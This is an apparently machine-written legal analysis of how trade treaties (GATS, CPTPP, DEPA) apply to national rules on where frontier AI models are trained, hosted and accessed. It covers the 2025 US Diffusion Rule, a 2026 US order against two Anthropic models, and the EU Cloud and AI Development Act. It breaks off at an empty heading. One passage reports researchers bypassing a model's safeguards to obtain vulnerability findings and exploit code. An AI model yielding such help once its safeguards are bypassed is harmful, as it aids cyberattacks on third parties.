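# National Restrictions on Where Frontier AI Models Are Trained and Hosted under Trade Law

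## Location rules for frontier AI and the treaties they meet

An AI location rule is a law or government order that limits where a company may train an AI model, where it may store and run the finished model, or who in other countries may use it. The United States issued such a rule in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. In June 2026 it ordered one AI company to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. That same month, the European Commission proposed that EU public bodies should generally buy cloud and AI services only from suppliers that keep their servers in the EU.

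AI companies sell the use of their models across borders, which trade lawyers class as trade in services. Location rules therefore fall under treaties in which governments have promised to keep their service markets open. The oldest and broadest is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the 1995 treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The CPTPP, a Trans-Pacific trade agreement in force since 2018, deals with server location directly in its chapter on electronic commerce. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore began in 2020, also deals with it directly. All three treaties contain exceptions, so a government that breaks a promise may still have a legal justification.

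### Weights, training and hosting

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train one with a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting an enormous body of text, images and computer code. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Developers measure training in operations (single additions or multiplications) and call the total training compute. American lawmakers have often used 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 58 days at full speed to reach that total.

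Hosting means storing the weights on servers and running the model there for users. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), running a model takes less computing power than training it, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers or the cloud. A person who types a question into a chatbot sends text to a server, perhaps in another country, and gets text back, but the weights stay on the server.

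Anyone writing a location rule needs to distinguish between hosting a model abroad and serving foreign users from home. Copying the weights to a foreign data centre sends the whole model abroad, and the developer cannot recall it if the copy leaks. If the developer instead serves foreign users from domestic servers, only the model's answers leave the country, and the developer can cut off access the same day.

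### Why a government might care

The most obvious reason for location rules is to prevent theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The file's security depends on the building, staff and network around it, and a government can set and check standards for these far more easily at home than abroad.

An official with the right powers can enter a data centre on national territory, demand records and halt a training run, but needs the other country's consent to do the same abroad.

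Moving servers into a country does not settle concerns about foreign law, because a company remains subject to the law of its home country wherever its servers are. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored in Frankfurt. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) rests partly on this concern. In papers accompanying the proposal, the Commission also concluded that keeping data inside the Union under earlier policies had met only part of the need. Some governments have therefore shifted their focus from where the servers are to who controls the company that owns them.

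Countries that mostly buy AI and cloud services worry about depending on foreign suppliers. According to the European Commission, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since, while three non-EU companies together hold over 70%. The Commission fears that a decision made abroad could interrupt service.

Location rules also serve industrial policy. Data centres bring investment and skilled jobs, and domestic suppliers gain when the state buys from them. The Commission proposes to judge its own Act partly by European providers' share of cloud revenue. Governments seldom act on a single motive, and the mixture matters in law because trade treaties excuse some aims but not the protection of domestic firms.

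### Four model rules

Real measures are long and mix several kinds of restriction. Four simplified rules make the legal questions easier to see.

- The home-training rule: developers may train frontier models only in data centres on national territory. The nearest American precedent is a 2025 rule under which some large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.
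- The home-hosting rule: a company may offer a frontier model to local users only if it hosts the model on national territory. The EU proposal contains a version of this for suppliers to public bodies.
- The trusted-provider rule: public bodies may buy AI and cloud services only from providers free of foreign control. The upper levels of the EU proposal come close to it.
- The foreign-access ban: domestic developers may not send weights abroad or let foreigners use the model without a licence. The American order of June 2026 was a ban of this type on two named models.

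### The Diffusion Rule of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, controlled model weights and chips.

The rule required a company to get a licence before sending the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to another country. Companies based in eighteen allied countries were exempt, while applicants elsewhere faced a presumption of refusal. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download.

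The rule sorted countries into three groups for chip purchases. The United States and the eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them. The remaining countries, a large majority, received quotas.

Cloud companies from the United States or an allied country could apply for a general approval that let them build data centres in the quota countries without asking each time. An approved company had to keep at least 75% of its total computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. An American company with a million chips would therefore have needed to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries, including at least 500,000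 in the United States, and could have put up to 70,000 in a country such as India or the United Arab Emirates.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and soured relations with the dozens of countries placed in a lower class. The rule is still a useful example because it set numerical limits on location. It also treated some trading partners better than others, and the GATS has an obligation aimed at that kind of unequal treatment.

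### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American company, released two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the company received the order, describes an export control directive issued under national security authorities. The directive suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) named the Commerce Department as the source of the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in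 real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone, including Americans.

American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That doctrine developed around laboratories and technical drawings, and the June order extended it to chatbot use. The Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, while the new order covered the use of models, even on servers in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users.

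According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the reason the company later pieced together. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is right, it would matter in a trade dispute, because barring foreigners from one model achieves little when they can get the same help from another made in China.

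The government has said little publicly. On 26 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). A department spokesman, Benno Kass, said the two weeks of talks were meant to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security. The partners that regained access then were American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government.

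On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious misuse, and computing power for joint research.

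### Executive Order 14409 and the model review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies sixty days to set up a review of new models. The agencies were to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

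The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets the order as continuing a mostly voluntary approach, with an emphasis on cybersecurity.

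Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to. Section 3 creates no licensing power, but the order leaves in place the government's existing powers under export control law, which it was using against Anthropic before the middle of the month. Developers who are thinking of declining the voluntary review know that the government has used these powers.

By October the review was working well enough that Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, and Conner listed as open questions which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question determines whether the review is also a location rule. If foreign governments and companies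 must wait while American partners go first, the framework works as a mild foreign-access ban, even if it is voluntary on paper.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The Commission wants to triple the Union's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but the proposal's procurement rules are the part that matters for trade law. They would set up four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require public bodies to use services that national authorities have recognised at the right level. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely. The rules would therefore apply to a ministry that uses a frontier model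 over the internet.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria for each level. Each level adds to the one below it, and the table lists only the criteria on location and control.

| Level | Who checks | Location | Foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself; a national authority reviews the evidence, except for small firms | Provider established in the Union; servers and customer data there unless the public body asks otherwise | Permissible, if the foreign country does not make providers report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
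| 2 | An independent auditor, every year | Servers and staff in the Union, with no opt-out; customer data there unless the public body asks otherwise | Permissible, if the provider shows that it can prevent foreign access to customer data, foreign shut-offs and the enforcement of foreign sanctions |
| 3 | An independent auditor, every year | As level 2, and staff must be Union citizens | None, except for providers from countries that the Commission has approved |
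| 4 | An independent auditor, every year, with a higher cybersecurity certificate | As level 3, with no opt-out for sensitive data | None, and no foreign party may have effective control over the software |

The criteria do not cover computer hardware, so a level 4 provider could run on American chips. At levels 2 to 4, providers may not allow data from a public body's use of the service to train any AI system that a foreign company operates.

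Member states would decide which level each public activity needs. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each state would assess the risks of its public activities and identify those that help to preserve public order, in fields such as energy, policing and defence. It would have to buy services at level 2, 3 or 4 for these activities, while the rest of the public sector would need level 1. A public body could depart from the rules if no recognised service exists, a recent tender drew no suitable bids, or the cost would be disproportionate.

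To approve a foreign country for level 3, the Commission would have to find that it meets all six conditions, including adequate data protection, a cloud market open to European providers, and the absence of any measure that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impedes the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States has lifted its order of 12 June but has kept the power to issue such orders, so it would probably struggle to meet the conditions on disruption and supply.

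Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says that Anthropic's models went offline nine days after the Commission unveiled its package, and that this gave the sovereignty agenda more prominence than any official communication could have. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank critical of the Act, accepts in a brief that the Act formally binds only the public sector, and cites the Commission's estimate that about 10% of public uses would need the highest levels. But ICLE expects that share to grow and the pressure to spill over into private markets. It also doubts that any provider of large AI or cloud workloads could honestly promise that no foreign government or supplier can affect its service.

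The Act is still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026 (Euronews, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026), and a week later the Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress. If Parliament and the Council of member states adopted it during 2027, the first risk assessments would be due in 2028, and public bodies would then have up to twelve months to move to another provider.

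The Commission maintains that the proposal fully respects the Union's international commitments, but the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several stakeholders, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The proposal repeatedly uses the term "public order", which also appears in a GATS exception. Whether that term covers digital sovereignty is a separate question.

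### Domestic training and hosting in existing law

Neither the American measures nor the European proposal clearly requires anyone to train a frontier model domestically. The Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have required a company to keep half of its computing power in the United States, but it did not specify what the company had to use that power for. The European proposal would require hosting in the Union only for services to public bodies, so a private company in France could still use a model hosted in the United States.

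Older laws on data come closer to a general hosting duty. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in China unless they pass a security assessment for the transfer. These laws do not specifically cover AI models, but they can determine where some of a developer's training takes place, because a developer that may not export data has to train on it in the country where it is held. A government that wanted to require domestic training or hosting would probably use these laws as a starting point.

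### Obligations, exceptions and the order of proof

Trade treaties contain obligations and exceptions to them. Governments promise, for example, to treat foreign service suppliers no worse than domestic ones, or not to require a company to place its servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. General exceptions, such as GATS Article XIV, excuse measures that serve listed public aims, and security exceptions, such as GATS Article XIV bis, excuse measures that protect a state's essential security interests. The CPTPP also excuses a server-location requirement that serves a "legitimate public policy objective" and meets further conditions. A panel, the ad hoc tribunal that decides a dispute, considers an exception only if it first finds a breach.

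Suppose country A adopts the home-hosting rule, and a developer in country B has been serving customers in A from data centres in B. Only governments can sue under these treaties, so B would have to bring the case. B must first show what the measure is and that A is responsible for it. It must then show that the treaty covers the measure. The GATS, for example, leaves most government procurement outside its main obligations, which matters for the trusted-provider rule. Finally, B must show that the measure breaks a particular promise. It needs a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument for the panel to rule for B if A made no reply.

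If A cannot rebut that case, it may still rely on an exception, but it then bears the burden of proof. A must name the exception and prove its conditions, typically that the rule serves an aim the exception covers and goes no further than that aim can justify.

In a 1997 dispute over American limits on imports of Indian wool shirts, the WTO's Appellate Body, its standing appeals tribunal, stated that whoever asserts a claim or a defence has to prove it. It applied this rule to services in 2005, in Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American laws against online gambling. Once a breach was established, the United States had to prove that its laws came under the exception for public morals and public order. The CPTPP's rules of procedure divide the burden of proof in the same way.

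The burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is thin or secret, as it often will be with frontier AI. A government that challenged the June order could easily have proved that the order existed and shut its nationals out. The United States would have had to justify the order, and Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the danger. A defence based on the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would meet the same difficulty. This is one attraction of security exceptions, which a state may judge for itself, at least in part.

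A complainant challenging the unpublished American review framework must prove the content of a measure it cannot read. The European proposal is the easiest of the three to challenge at the first stage because its criteria on foreign control are public. The EU would have the harder task of showing that foreign control of a cloud provider endangers public order.

### Who belongs to which treaty

The GATS binds all WTO members, more than 160 governments, including the United States, the EU, China and Russia. Each member's commitments vary by sector. The CPTPP's twelve parties are Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, Vietnam and, since December 2024, the United Kingdom. South Korea joined the three founders of DEPA in 2024. China has applied to join both the CPTPP and DEPA.

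Neither the United States nor the EU belongs to the CPTPP or DEPA. The United States signed the CPTPP's predecessor, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in 2016 but withdrew in January 2017, before the agreement took effect. The two governments behind the most prominent measures on frontier AI have therefore not accepted the CPTPP's and DEPA's bans on server-location requirements, although each has made similar promises to particular partners, the United States to Canada and Mexico and the EU to Britain. Towards most of the world, their location rules are subject only to the GATS.

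## Whether a location rule breaches the GATS

Most GATS claims against a location rule depend on what the defending government has promised about the service in question. But the duty to treat all trading partners equally applies even where the government has promised nothing.

### Which AI activities are services

The GATS, an annex to the *Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1995), applies to government measures "affecting trade in services". It excludes only services that a state supplies neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers. A measure can be a decision about a single company, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would count as one.

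A developer that trains a model on its own chips for its own use neither buys nor sells a service. The position is less clear if the developer plans to sell access to the model, because the GATS definition of supplying a service includes producing it as well as selling and delivering it. A complainant could plausibly argue that training is the production stage, but this argument is untested.

Renting out cloud computing power is plainly a service, and so is selling access to a model through a website or programming interface. Licensing a model's weights is harder to classify because the customer gets a copy and runs it on its own machines. That looks more like selling software, which lawyers have treated sometimes as a good and sometimes as a service.

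### The four modes of supply

The GATS divides trade in services into four modes, and governments make separate promises for each.

- Mode 1, cross-border supply: a user in country A sends questions to a model on servers in country B.
- Mode 2, consumption abroad: a customer from A travels to B and uses the service there.
- Mode 3, commercial presence: a company from B opens a subsidiary or a data centre in A.
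- Mode 4, presence of natural persons: an engineer from B travels to A to install a model for a client.

Digital services are hard to classify as mode 1 or mode 2. If a company in country A uploads its data to a data centre in country B and trains a model there, the data centre could be seen as supplying a service across the border (mode 1), or the company as consuming a service abroad (mode 2). The classification matters only when a government has promised more for one mode than for the other.

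Under mode 3, a company's nationality depends on who owns or controls it. Ownership means holding more than half of the equity, and control means having the power to appoint most of the directors or otherwise legally direct the company's actions. An Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company therefore counts as an American supplier when it sells in Ireland.

Location rules interfere mainly with cross-border supply (mode 1). Peng's *Data-Driven Platform as Service* reports that about 30% of members' market access commitments for mode 1 have no limitations, compared with 15% for commercial presence (mode 3). Negotiators in the early 1990s thought cross-border supply barely mattered for most services, so they made commitments on it without asking for much in return.

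### Finding AI in a classification from 1991

Each WTO member has a schedule, which lists the service sectors it has agreed to open and the conditions it attached. Most members based their schedules on W/120, a list of services that the secretariat of the GATT, the older agreement on trade in goods, circulated in July 1991. W/120 has eleven broad sectors and more than 150 subsectors, nearly all with a matching code from the Central Product Classification (CPC), a United Nations catalogue of goods and services.

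Computer and related services (CPC 84) include advice on installing hardware (841), software implementation (842), data processing (843), databases (844), and other services such as maintenance. The United States scheduled all the computer subsectors in W/120 except airline reservation systems. The United States and the EU both committed to nearly unrestricted access for modes 1 to 3. China's commitments are narrower and require joint ventures for some computer services.

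Renting compute fits this old catalogue well because the data processing group includes time-sharing, the sale of time on another firm's computer. Many businesses bought computing this way in the 1970s. Access to a frontier model also looks like data processing, since a remote machine performs calculations on the customer's text. Adapting a model to a client's needs resembles software implementation.

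A defending government would try to classify the service under a different heading. The telecommunications part of W/120 includes entries for online information retrieval and online data processing. In *Reading the Trade Tea Leaves*, Blume expects Russia, China and EU states to argue that any dispute over data belongs there, because their telecommunications commitments contain more exemptions. The EU might also classify a model that produces video as an audiovisual service, a sector in which it made no commitments. Lawyers have already disagreed over how to classify Google's search engine. Peng lists six subsectors that scholars have proposed or rejected for it, and thinks it fits none of them perfectly.

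The choice matters because a service can belong to only one subsector. The WTO's Appellate Body held this in 2005 in Antigua and Barbuda's gambling case, reasoning that a government's obligations would otherwise depend on which of two headings a panel picked. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" and argued that it had never meant to include gambling. It lost on that point because a government's private expectations when it wrote its schedule do not determine what the schedule covers, although the Appellate Body criticised the panel for relying too heavily on dictionaries.

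In *China – Certain Measures Affecting Electronic Payment Services* (2012), a WTO panel had to classify the services that card companies such as Visa provide between a shopper's bank and a shop's bank. These companies run the network, approve purchases, calculate what each bank owes and help to settle the debts. China wanted to treat clearing and settlement as a separate activity outside its promises. The panel took the services as the American complaint had described them, treated them as one integrated whole and found that they came under China's promise on "all payment and money transmission services". JD Supra reported that American officials later stressed the importance of this point.

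A chatbot subscription also bundles hosting, search, calculation and billing. If a panel classified each component separately, the defending government could cast doubt on the rest by pointing to a single component its commitments don't cover. The payments ruling makes that tactic harder to use and gives complainants a reason to describe the service carefully at the start.

In 2007 a group of WTO members that included the United States, the EU and Japan circulated an understanding that CPC 84 covers all computer and related services, including new ones, but that a different service delivered by computer, such as banking, stays under its own heading. The understanding does not bind other members, but the United States and the EU would find it hard to argue against it. It is difficult to apply to models that do professional work. If a company sells an AI system that prepares tax returns, a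 panel might classify the service as accounting, and would then have to examine the commitments on accounting.

### Promises older than the technology

The market for large language models did not exist when governments signed the GATS in 1994, so a defending government could argue that it cannot have promised to open it.

China made a similar argument about online music. It had agreed in 2001 to open "sound recording distribution services", but its rules barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically. China maintained that its promise covered only discs and tapes, and that other governments should negotiate if they wanted more. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this in December 2009, finding the words in China's schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It noted that members make these promises for an indefinite period,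 and that if words kept their meaning from the day of signing, identical promises would cover different things depending on when each country joined.

This ruling helps a complainant in an AI case, though less than it first appears to. The Appellate Body also thought that the 2001 meaning of the words would have led to the same result, because "distribution" already covered intangible things. The panel had found that companies could sell music electronically before China joined the WTO, and the service was still the distribution of recorded music, by a new route. A frontier model is arguably a new service, and Peng asks how to distinguish new services from new ways of supplying old ones. She warns that the Appellate Body's approach, taken to an extreme, would automatically update trade commitments with every generation of technology.

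The objection is weak for hosting and compute rental, since customers were buying both long before 1994. For a model that writes and reasons, a complainant would have to persuade the panel that the customer is still buying data processing. The panel would more likely than not agree, because the wording of CPC 84 is generic. The United States would be in a weak position to argue otherwise, having argued in the music case that governments could not renegotiate every time a new technology appeared. In 2020, China also relied on US commitments on computer services, among others, when it accused the United States of breaking WTO rules with its measures against TikTok and WeChat.

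### Market access and the zero quota

Once a government has opened a sector, Article XVI of the GATS forbids the following measures unless the government's schedule reserves them: limits on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions, the amount of output or the number of staff; rules that dictate a supplier's legal form; and caps on foreign shareholding. The list does not mention where servers are located, so a complainant must show that a location rule falls under one of these headings.

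In the gambling case, the United States argued that its ban on online betting was not a quota, because it contained no number and Article XVI refers to limits "in the form of" numerical quotas. The Appellate Body answered that zero is a quantity. It added that the treaty defines a monopoly as one established "formally or in effect", which suggested that the drafters were not much concerned with form. Guidelines from 1993 also gave a nationality requirement as an example of a measure equivalent to a zero quota. The Appellate Body concluded that a government that has fully opened a sector to cross-border supply breaches its commitment if it prohibits even one means of delivering the service across the border.

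Many scholars object to this holding. Regan (2007), in *A Gambling Paradox*, argues that a ban that applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers is not a quota. *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a comment for an American Law Institute project on WTO cases, finds it inconceivable that the drafters meant to condemn ordinary regulation merely because it has the effect of a quota. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, note that a similar measure on goods would have come under the rule against discrimination instead.

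Their criticism is much weaker against a home-hosting rule. Regan's objection depends on the ban being neutral between domestic and foreign suppliers, and he thinks the Appellate Body mostly viewed the American law that way. A home-hosting rule is not neutral, because it prohibits only supply from outside the country. Even a panel that sympathised with the critics could therefore find a breach without extending the gambling ruling.

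The defending government has two better replies. It can say that its rule regulates the quality of the service, as a security standard does, and does not restrict quantity. The Appellate Body deliberately declined to draw a general line between the two kinds of measure. The government can also rely on a footnote to Article XVI that exempts limits on inputs from the ban on output limits, since servers are an input to a chatbot. But the footnote qualifies only that ban, and the Appellate Body found that the American prohibition also limited the number of suppliers.

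A government might also try to avoid Article XVI by regulating customers, for instance by forbidding companies to use a model hosted abroad. In the gambling case, the panel found that Antigua had not shown that four state laws aimed at gamblers breached Article XVI. A rule aimed at customers would still have to comply with the national treatment obligation, which covers every measure affecting the purchase or use of a service.

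### National treatment

Article XVII requires a government to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than like domestic ones, again only in the sectors it has opened. The test is whether the measure changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic firms, so even rules that are identical for foreign and domestic firms can breach it.

In the payments case, China had not shut foreigners out by law. Chinese rules required every bank card used for domestic transactions between banks to carry the logo of China UnionPay, the national card network, and required terminals to accept UnionPay cards. Banks could add a foreign network's logo. The United States argued that the rules together amounted to a monopoly because a bank that had to join UnionPay had little reason to pay for a second network. The panel found nothing in the documents that excluded other networks from the main domestic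 market, but it did find a monopoly over clearing for some transactions involving Hong Kong and Macao.

According to Hoekman and Meagher, the panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* found no breach of market access, because China's rules did not explicitly limit foreign entry, but did find a breach of national treatment. This is right about the main market, but the panel also found that the Hong Kong and Macao monopoly breached market access. A government that made foreign AI services carry a domestic competitor's product would face the same national treatment problem as China.

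The case also shows that a country can promise national treatment for a service without promising market access. China had not opened its market to cross-border card services, but the panel found that it had promised national treatment for them, as Mondaq explained at the time. A complainant should therefore check both the market access and national treatment columns of a schedule before ruling out a claim under mode 1.

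Defending governments sometimes cite a GATS footnote under which they need not make up for disadvantages that come with being foreign. They might argue that a foreign developer naturally has its servers abroad. But in 2000, a panel in a dispute over Canada's car industry held that the footnote does not excuse a measure that itself tilts competition against foreign suppliers. A security motive does not help at this stage either. In 2016, in a case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body held that the test of less favourable treatment does not include a separate inquiry into the government's reasons, which are considered under the exceptions.

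### Equal treatment of trading partners

Under the most-favoured-nation obligation in Article II, a member must treat the services and suppliers of every other member at least as well as like services and suppliers from any other country. The obligation applies to all sectors, including those a government never committed to open. Members could list exemptions when they joined, but a government cannot simply add one now for AI.

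Lists of trusted countries are vulnerable to challenge under the GATS. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) makes this point about the EU's personal data rules, which let data move more easily to countries whose protection the EU has approved. A rule that required models to be hosted at home but let allies serve users from abroad would likewise favor some countries over others.

The GATS allows members of a broad trade agreement to give each other better access. Under Article VII a government may also recognise another country's standards or licences, but it must then give other WTO members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs are as good. A list of approved countries based on published security criteria, and open to any country that meets them, would be far easier to defend than a list of military allies.

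### Why the foreign-access ban fits badly

These rules are written for complaints by countries whose companies want to sell abroad. A foreign-access ban instead restricts the government's own exporters and injures customers in other countries. Articles XVI and XVII protect the services and suppliers "of any other Member", so neither article protects a Brazilian user cut off from an American model or the model's American developer. The GATS has no general prohibition on export restrictions.

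That leaves mainly Article II, which is an awkward fit because it too refers to other members' services and suppliers. A complainant could not rest its case on chatbot users alone and would do better to argue on behalf of companies that supply services of their own. Suppose the United States licensed a model to software firms in Japan but not in India, and firms from both countries sold to American clients. India could argue that its software firms were treated worse than Japan's because they could not license the model. No panel has ruled on a claim quite like this.

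The June 2026 order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. A foreign-owned consultancy in New York, staffed partly by foreign nationals, is a supplier under mode 3. If it loses access to a model that its American competitors can use, its home government can claim a breach of national treatment in any sector the United States has opened. On that ground, the order was easier to challenge than the licensing of weights sent abroad.

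### Whether weights are goods

If weights were goods, Article XI of the GATT would apply, and it forbids almost all bans and restrictions on exports other than duties and charges. Licensing requirements count as restrictions when officials have discretion to refuse. The complainant would not need to show a scheduled commitment or discrimination.

A drive holding a copy of the weights is a physical object, and customs officers classify recorded media as goods. The Chinese publications dispute supports treating the drive as a good. The Appellate Body applied China's commitments on trade in goods to films on physical reels, even though showing films is a service. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses whether this holding means that a paper lottery ticket is a good, which would make a restriction on lotteries a restriction on trade in goods.

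Few developers ship weights on physical media. Weights sent over a network have no carrier medium and do not go through customs, and WTO members have argued since the late 1990s over whether downloads are goods, services or something else. Some scholars prefer to put data under the GATT because its commitments are stronger, as Blume notes, though he analyses data transfers under the GATS. A panel would probably treat a network transfer as a service or leave the question open. The result is hard to defend on principle, since the same file would have stronger legal protection on a hard drive carried across the border than when sent over a network.

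The WTO has also accepted that the GATT and the GATS can apply to different aspects of one measure. A complainant would therefore bring claims under both agreements, and the claim under GATT Article XI would be strongest against a licence requirement that expressly covers physical copies. The GATT clearly applied to the chip quotas in the American Diffusion Rule, because chips are goods.

### Government purchasing

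The GATS obligations on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment do not apply to rules on services that government agencies buy for governmental purposes (Article XIII). A ministry that accepts only domestically controlled cloud providers for its own office work therefore breaches none of these obligations.

The carve-out does not cover services bought for commercial resale, or for use in supplying other services for sale. It covers purchases by a tax office. It probably does not cover a state-owned electricity company that uses a model to run its customer service, even if national law calls the company a public body. This limit would matter for the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act if governments applied its higher levels to public companies that charge for what they provide.

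About fifty WTO members, including the EU states, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, have made separate promises in the Government Procurement Agreement. Article IV forbids covered public buyers to discriminate against suppliers from other parties, or to treat a locally established supplier worse because of its degree of foreign affiliation or ownership. The trusted-provider rule comes close to doing the second.

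The agreement covers only the agencies, services and contract values that each party has listed. The American list leaves out time-sharing and several other computer services, and the EU covers a service for another party's suppliers only if that party covers it too. American cloud companies may therefore have a weaker claim in Europe than Japanese ones. The agreement has its own exceptions, worded differently from those in the GATS, including one for purchases indispensable for national security.

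### Findings on the four rules

The home-training rule probably breaches the GATS, but only in part. For developers that would otherwise rent foreign compute, it reduces cross-border supply of a scheduled service to zero. Foreign clouds may still sell compute for other work, but the panel in the gambling case held that a ban on part of an opened sector counts, and the United States did not appeal that holding. If the rule also kept models trained abroad off the local market, foreign developers would have a claim under both Article XVI and Article XVII. Other governments have little to complain about when the rule merely stops a domestic developer from training in its own foreign data centre.

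The home-hosting rule is the clearest breach. In a country that has opened data processing under mode 1, as the United States and the EU have, it prohibits what the government promised to allow. It also breaches national treatment, since domestic developers usually have local servers already and foreign ones must build or rent them. Blume reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about Russia's law on storing personal data at home, which he expected to fail under Articles XVI and XVII and under Article VI, which requires governments to administer their service regulations reasonably. A country that never opened computer services could adopt the rule without a breach, provided it treated all foreign countries alike.

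The trusted-provider rule does not breach the GATS as long as it covers only what the state buys for its own use. It probably breaches the Government Procurement Agreement where a party has listed the service and the agency. If the state extended the rule to companies that sell to the public, Article XIII of the GATS would no longer protect it, and excluding foreign-controlled providers would openly violate national treatment in any scheduled sector.

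The foreign-access ban mostly complies with the GATS. A uniform ban on users abroad breaches neither the market access nor the national treatment obligation. A ban that exempts favoured countries could be challenged under Article II, though the claim would be difficult, and a ban that covers foreign-owned businesses on national territory probably breaches Article XVII. If the government also stops physical copies of the weights at the border, it breaches Article XI of the GATT.

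## The ban on server-location requirements in the CPTPP and DEPA

The GATS generally lets a government require local hosting in a sector it never opened. The twelve CPTPP parties have given up most of that freedom. Article 14.13 of the agreement generally bans server-location requirements, and a party that wanted to exempt a sector had to list it as a reservation.

Negotiators agreed on the wording in 2015 for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the CPTPP kept it unchanged. The wording does not mention AI. The regional policy network PECC (2025) has recommended replacing the e-commerce chapter with a broader one that covers cloud computing and AI governance. For now, a panel would have to apply the 2015 wording to data centres that the negotiators did not have in mind.

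In the first paragraph of Article 14.13, the parties recognise that each government may have its own rules on the use of computing facilities, including rules on security and confidentiality. The second paragraph bans a government from requiring a "covered person" to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory "as a condition for conducting business" there. The third excuses some measures that pursue a legitimate public policy objective. The first paragraph does not excuse a breach of the ban, though a defending government would probably quote it. It leaves governments free to require encryption or armed guards at a data centre, wherever the data centre is.

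### Computing facilities

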